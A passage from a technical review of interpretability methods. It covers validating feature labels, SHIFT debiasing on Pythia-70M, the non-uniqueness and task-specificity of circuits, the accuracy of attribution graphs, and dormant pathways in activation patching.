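An ablation can have the expected effect even if the feature's label is wrong. Ameisen and colleagues could check their labels unusually well for addition, because they could plot each feature's activation on every pair of two-digit numbers. They had made many mistakes when labelling from ordinary text. For example, they thought one feature was for sums ending in 5, when it was for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9.

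Suppressing the feature would disrupt the final 5 in the answer to "36+59" under either label. The two labels lead to different predictions for "37+58", whose answer also ends in 5 but which doesn't involve a 6 or a 9. A good test of a label therefore needs inputs for which the plausible labels lead to different predictions, preferably inputs that weren't used to choose the label. Ameisen and colleagues expect labels to be even less reliable for vaguer topics such as refusal, where nobody can list every possible input.

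### SHIFT

Marks and colleagues ran such a test on a whole group of labels. Their method, SHIFT (Sparse Human-Interpretable Feature Trimming), removes features that a person considers irrelevant to a classifier's task. They trained a classifier on Pythia-70M's activations to tell professors from nurses by their biographies. Every professor in the training data was a man and every nurse was a woman, so the classifier could label every training example correctly by detecting gender, and no one could tell from the training data whether it did.

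They used the same data to build a zero-ablation circuit for the classifier, which contained 67 features. They labelled each feature by looking at the ordinary text that activated it most and at the words whose probabilities changed most when they ablated it. They judged 55 of them irrelevant to profession, such as those that promote words associated with women, and set these to zero. Then they tested the classifier on equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses.

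In the table, gender accuracy is how often the classifier's answer matches the person's gender, so a classifier that ignores gender should score about 50%. The last two columns, which are not in the paper, follow from the first two because the four groups are the same size. If p is profession accuracy and g is gender accuracy, accuracy is p + g − 0.5 on people who fit the training pattern and p − g + 0.5 on those who don't.

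| Classifier | Profession accuracy | Gender accuracy | Male professors, female nurses | Female professors, male nurses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 99.3% | 24.5% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 92.5% | 84.5% |
| SHIFT, then retrained on the same data | 93.1% | 52.0% | 95.1% | 91.1% |
| 55 features chosen using gender labels | 88.5% | 54.3% | 92.8% | 84.2% |
| 55 neurons chosen using gender labels | 75.5% | 73.2% | 98.7% | 52.3% |
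| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 92.4% | 93.6% |

This is stronger evidence than most interventions provide. The labels led to a prediction about female professors and male nurses, who were absent from the data used to train the classifier and find the circuit, and accuracy on them rose from 24.5% to 84.5%. General damage would have pushed profession accuracy towards 50%, but it went up. Accuracy fell by about 7 points on male professors and female nurses, the groups in the training data, but a classifier trained on balanced data did no better on them, so the drop is roughly what we would expect from a classifier that can no longer use gender. Choosing features by human judgement also worked about as well as choosing them with gender labels from the balanced data.

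The experiment does not show what any single feature does. If several of the 55 carry the same information about gender, removing just one might have no effect. Others might have had no influence, or might also carry information about profession. A few wrong labels could easily go unnoticed in a group this large. Restoring the features one at a time and checking whether gender accuracy rises would help, although redundant features might each restore the whole effect. Removing 55 of the 67 features at random would also help show how much of the improvement depends on the labels.

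Marks and colleagues had also designed the training data, so they knew to look for a gender signal. Finding an unexpected signal could be harder.

### Whether another circuit would fit equally well

Suppose ten features each contribute 0.4 to a logit difference of 4.0, and we accept any circuit that reaches at least 2.0. Any five of the features are enough, so there are 252 equally good circuits of the smallest size. The five features left out of any one of these circuits form another.

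Chen, Jin and colleagues prove a more general version. If the contributions of a model's connections roughly add up, there are so many possible subsets of connections that some very different ones must give nearly the same total. To find real examples, they searched for a circuit that did the task with everything else set to zero, then searched again with a penalty for reusing the same connections. On the prompts about names, this produced two circuits with 1,158 and 1,289 connections, both 100% accurate. The circuits shared 96 connections, or 4.1% of all those in either circuit.

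The two circuits share twice as many connections as would be expected by chance, although the researchers describe this overlap as close to chance. Two random sets of these sizes, drawn from about 32,500 possible connections, would share about 46. Some of the connections the circuits share may be essential to both.

The circuits found in 20 such searches had an average accuracy of 99.6% but only 11 connections in common. Those 11 connections were over 90% accurate by themselves, so the circuits were more alike than the small overlap suggests. The three connections in the circuit described above were among the 11. Removing those three lowered the circuits' average accuracy to 52.3%, and searches that excluded them found no circuit above 80%.

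Chen, Jin and colleagues still argue that the core is dispensable, because they found good circuits without it when they treated the task's two word orders separately. But separating them makes the task much easier. If the repeated name is always the second of the two introduced, the right answer is always the first name, so a circuit only has to choose by position. These results are good evidence that most of a circuit can vary, but weaker evidence that circuits for the full task have no common core.

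The circuits also varied partly because the search requirements were loose. With another search method, the researchers could require a circuit either to get the answer right or to match the full model's probabilities for every word. On the prompts about names, the least similar pair of circuits overlapped by 6.4% under the first requirement and 34% under the second. Loose requirements do not explain all of the variety, however, since one established method gave substantially different circuits when the researchers changed only the order in which it tested attention heads.

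The circuit found also depends on the attribution method. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, two methods produced circuits of attention heads and MLPs for the same task with an average overlap of 0.23, where 1 means identical. One of those methods produced circuits for two different tasks with an overlap of 0.56.

Even a perfect circuit can have several interpretations. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) trained a tiny network to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The network had two hidden layers of three neurons, so the researchers could test every possible circuit. They found 85 that computed XOR perfectly, and each had, on average, about 536 consistent assignments of logic gates to its neurons. One interpretation might be "either input, but not both", and another "the first without the second, or the second without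 the first". Larger networks had more explanations, but training on several tasks at once reduced the number.

These networks are far simpler than language models, and the circuits of Chen, Jin and colleagues have no sparse features. We therefore don't know how many feature circuits would fit a typical behaviour. Still, high faithfulness alone is no reason to think that a circuit is the only one that fits.

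Both groups defend circuits despite these results. Chen, Jin and colleagues say the circuits they found are meaningful and causally relevant, and that we should treat each as one of many valid ways to produce the behaviour. Méloux and colleagues point out that an explanation may not need to be unique if it lets us predict and control the model. Lagrangian and Hamiltonian mechanics, for example, describe physical systems differently but make the same predictions.

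This defence is reasonable when the circuit is a tool for prediction. It helps less if someone wants to remove a dangerous ability by ablating a circuit, because another circuit might preserve that ability.

### Whether it holds on other inputs and only for this task

A circuit found on one set of prompts may not work on slightly different ones. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) compared circuits for variants of the same task that differed in complexity, syntax or subject matter. The average overlap of their top-ranked connections ranged from 0.30 to 0.66, depending on the task, the model and the type of variation. In one case of poor transfer, a variant's own circuit had a faithfulness of 93%, while a circuit from another variant had 39%.

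*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* asks whether a circuit stays the same from prompt to prompt within a task, and whether it belongs to that task in particular. The study covered five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters and six tasks: addition, Boolean logic, the familiar prompts about two names, questions about the colours of objects, and easy and hard science questions. For each task, the researchers did the following:

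1. They found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts by keeping the 10% of nodes with the highest attribution scores.
2. They defined the task's circuit as the nodes that appeared in at least half of those circuits.
3. They measured reuse, the average share of a single prompt's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit.
4. On 200 other prompts, they compared the accuracy lost by ablating the task's own circuit with the average loss from ablating the other five tasks' circuits. The difference is the specificity gap.

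In Gemma-2-2B, they repeated this with sparse features:

| Nodes | Reuse | Specificity gap (share of original accuracy) |
|---|---|---|
| Attention heads and MLPs | 91–100%, depending on the task | −0.2% |
| Neurons | 9.4% on average | 29.7% |
| Sparse features | 17.3% on average | 28.3% |

Circuits of heads and MLPs hardly change between prompts, but they are not specific to a task, since ablating another task's circuit does just as much damage. Feature circuits are far more specific, but each prompt uses mostly different features. Feature reuse across prompts was 41% for addition and 2–5% for Boolean logic and the science questions.

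A circuit can be specific to one task without being isolated from others. On the tasks where feature circuits mattered, ablating a task's own circuit removed 55–100% of its accuracy, but ablating another task's circuit still removed 26–31%.

A circuit averaged over many prompts can miss features that matter for individual prompts, as it did for the prompts about names. The average circuit for this task had 256 features, and ablating all of them left accuracy at 100%. But when the researchers ablated the top 10% of features for each prompt, the log-probability of the right name fell by 12 to 20, making it at least 160,000 times less likely. They conclude that the shared features represent the sentence template, while the features that pick out the name vary from prompt to prompt. If we only ablated the average circuit and saw no effect, we would therefore learn little about how the model handles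 any one sentence.

Feature splitting doesn't appear to be the main reason for the low reuse, though it might lead different prompts to activate different fragments of one concept. When the researchers tried a dictionary four times as large on three tasks, reuse stayed about the same on two and fell slightly on addition. But both dictionaries could already have split the important concepts, so splitting could still explain some of the low reuse.

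Circuits of larger components aren't always interchangeable between tasks. *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* (2026) compared circuits made of the top-scoring 2.5% of components in five models. Arithmetic circuits had limited overlap with linguistic circuits, and each kind did poorly on the other kind of task. Smaller circuits may leave out more of what all tasks share, so a claim that a circuit is specific to a task should state the circuit's size and the tasks compared.

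### How well attribution graphs predict perturbations

Ameisen and colleagues tested how well attribution graphs predict the effects of edits to the original model. On 20 prompts, they ablated every feature in the graph and measured how much each later feature changed. They compared these changes with the graph's influence scores, which add up the direct and indirect paths between two features. The average rank correlation was 0.72, where 1 would mean that the scores and the measured changes had exactly the same order.

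This is good evidence that the graphs help identify which features affect which others. But the comparison ignored whether each effect was positive or negative, and a rank correlation doesn't measure whether the predicted sizes are right. Constrained patching also nearly guarantees the agreement for direct effects.

When Ameisen and colleagues made the same change in the original and replacement models, the effects differed more with each layer. After one layer, the two effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, an angle of about 37 degrees. The squared difference between them was about 0.4 times the squared length of the change. Two vectors of equal length at that angle would give the same ratio (2 − 2 × 0.8 = 0.4), so the replacement model's error at this point seems to be mainly in direction. Its errors in size become much larger in later layers. Ameisen and colleagues suspect this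 is because the replacement model holds the normalisation factors fixed.

Their case studies were more successful than these averages might suggest, but they were also less demanding, since most tested only whether changing a group of features had effects in the expected direction. Ameisen and colleagues describe this validation as very coarse. It supports a claim such as "these features promote that group", but not a numerical prediction for a single feature many layers later.

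### Edits that use a dormant pathway

An edit can produce the expected output through a route that the model doesn't normally use. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* illustrates this with a small network that has three hidden units. In a version with numbers, the network's output equals its input x:

- h₁ = x, but the output ignores it.
- h₂ = 0 on every input, although the output adds 2h₂.
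- h₃ = x, and the output adds h₃.

All the information passes through h₃. Suppose we run the network on x = 1 and patch in the activation from x = 5, but only along the direction halfway between h₁ and h₂. The hidden units change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. Patching h₃ gives the same result, even though h₃ hasn't changed here. h₂ is normally dormant, but the edit sets it to half the difference between the two inputs' h₁ values.

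We can detect a dormant pathway by patching only the part of the direction that affects the output. Here that part is h₂, which is 0 in both runs, so patching it does nothing. If the patch had kept most of its effect, that would have been evidence against a dormant pathway.

In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) propose comparing any such edit with a patch of the whole activation at the same site. The whole patch involves no training, so it shows what the network itself transmits there. They prove that, for small changes, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole. In the example, patching the chosen direction adds 4 to the output, patching h₃ adds 4, and patching the one remaining direction subtracts 4, for a total of 4. If the output added 3h₂ instead, the chosen direction would add 6, which is more than patching everything. When a part has a larger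 effect than the whole, this means only that the other parts together push the output the other way, not that the part is a purer version of the concept.

Distributed alignment search (DAS) trains a direction so that patching it produces the desired answer, and patching that direction often has a much larger effect than patching everything. On a movie-review task in six small models, patching a single direction just before the output changed the answer by 2.0 to 4.8 times as much as patching everything when the direction was trained with the usual objective. Most of the excess disappeared when Tanyel and Ayvaz trained the direction to match the effect of the whole patch instead of maximising the desired answer. Deeper inside the models, some trained directions changed the output at sites where the whole patch had no significant effect, largely by changing where the model attended.

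Sparse features should be less prone to this problem because dictionary training doesn't reward effects on the output. But researchers then select the features with the largest effects, and often the layers and scaling factors that work best, and this selection may favour unusual routes. Multiplying feature 1 by −5 lowers the logit difference by 12.0, three times the total that its site contributes. Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend comparing the effect with the site's total for dictionary features too, although these features are not perpendicular and their effects need not add up to that total.

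Not everyone considers dormant pathways a problem. Replying to the original argument, Wu and colleagues (2024) say that an explanation found with DAS is still useful if it lets us predict and manipulate the model. According to Tanyel and Ayvaz, Wu and colleagues would regard genuine cases as "evidence of latent causal structure rather than a worrisome illusion". After all, the pathway is part of the network, and some unusual input might activate it. Tanyel and Ayvaz accept that their comparison can't settle whether to call such an effect an illusion, but it does show how much of the effect the network produces at that site without a trained direction.

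Suppose developers train an edit to stop a model's harmful behaviour, and the behaviour disappears in their tests. The edit may have blocked the mechanism that causes the behaviour, or it may have suppressed the output through another route and left the mechanism intact. In the second case, the behaviour might return on inputs where the edit works less well. Tanyel and Ayvaz raise this possibility but did not test it. They patched activations from one input into another, and they note that ablation and steering would need a different standard of comparison.
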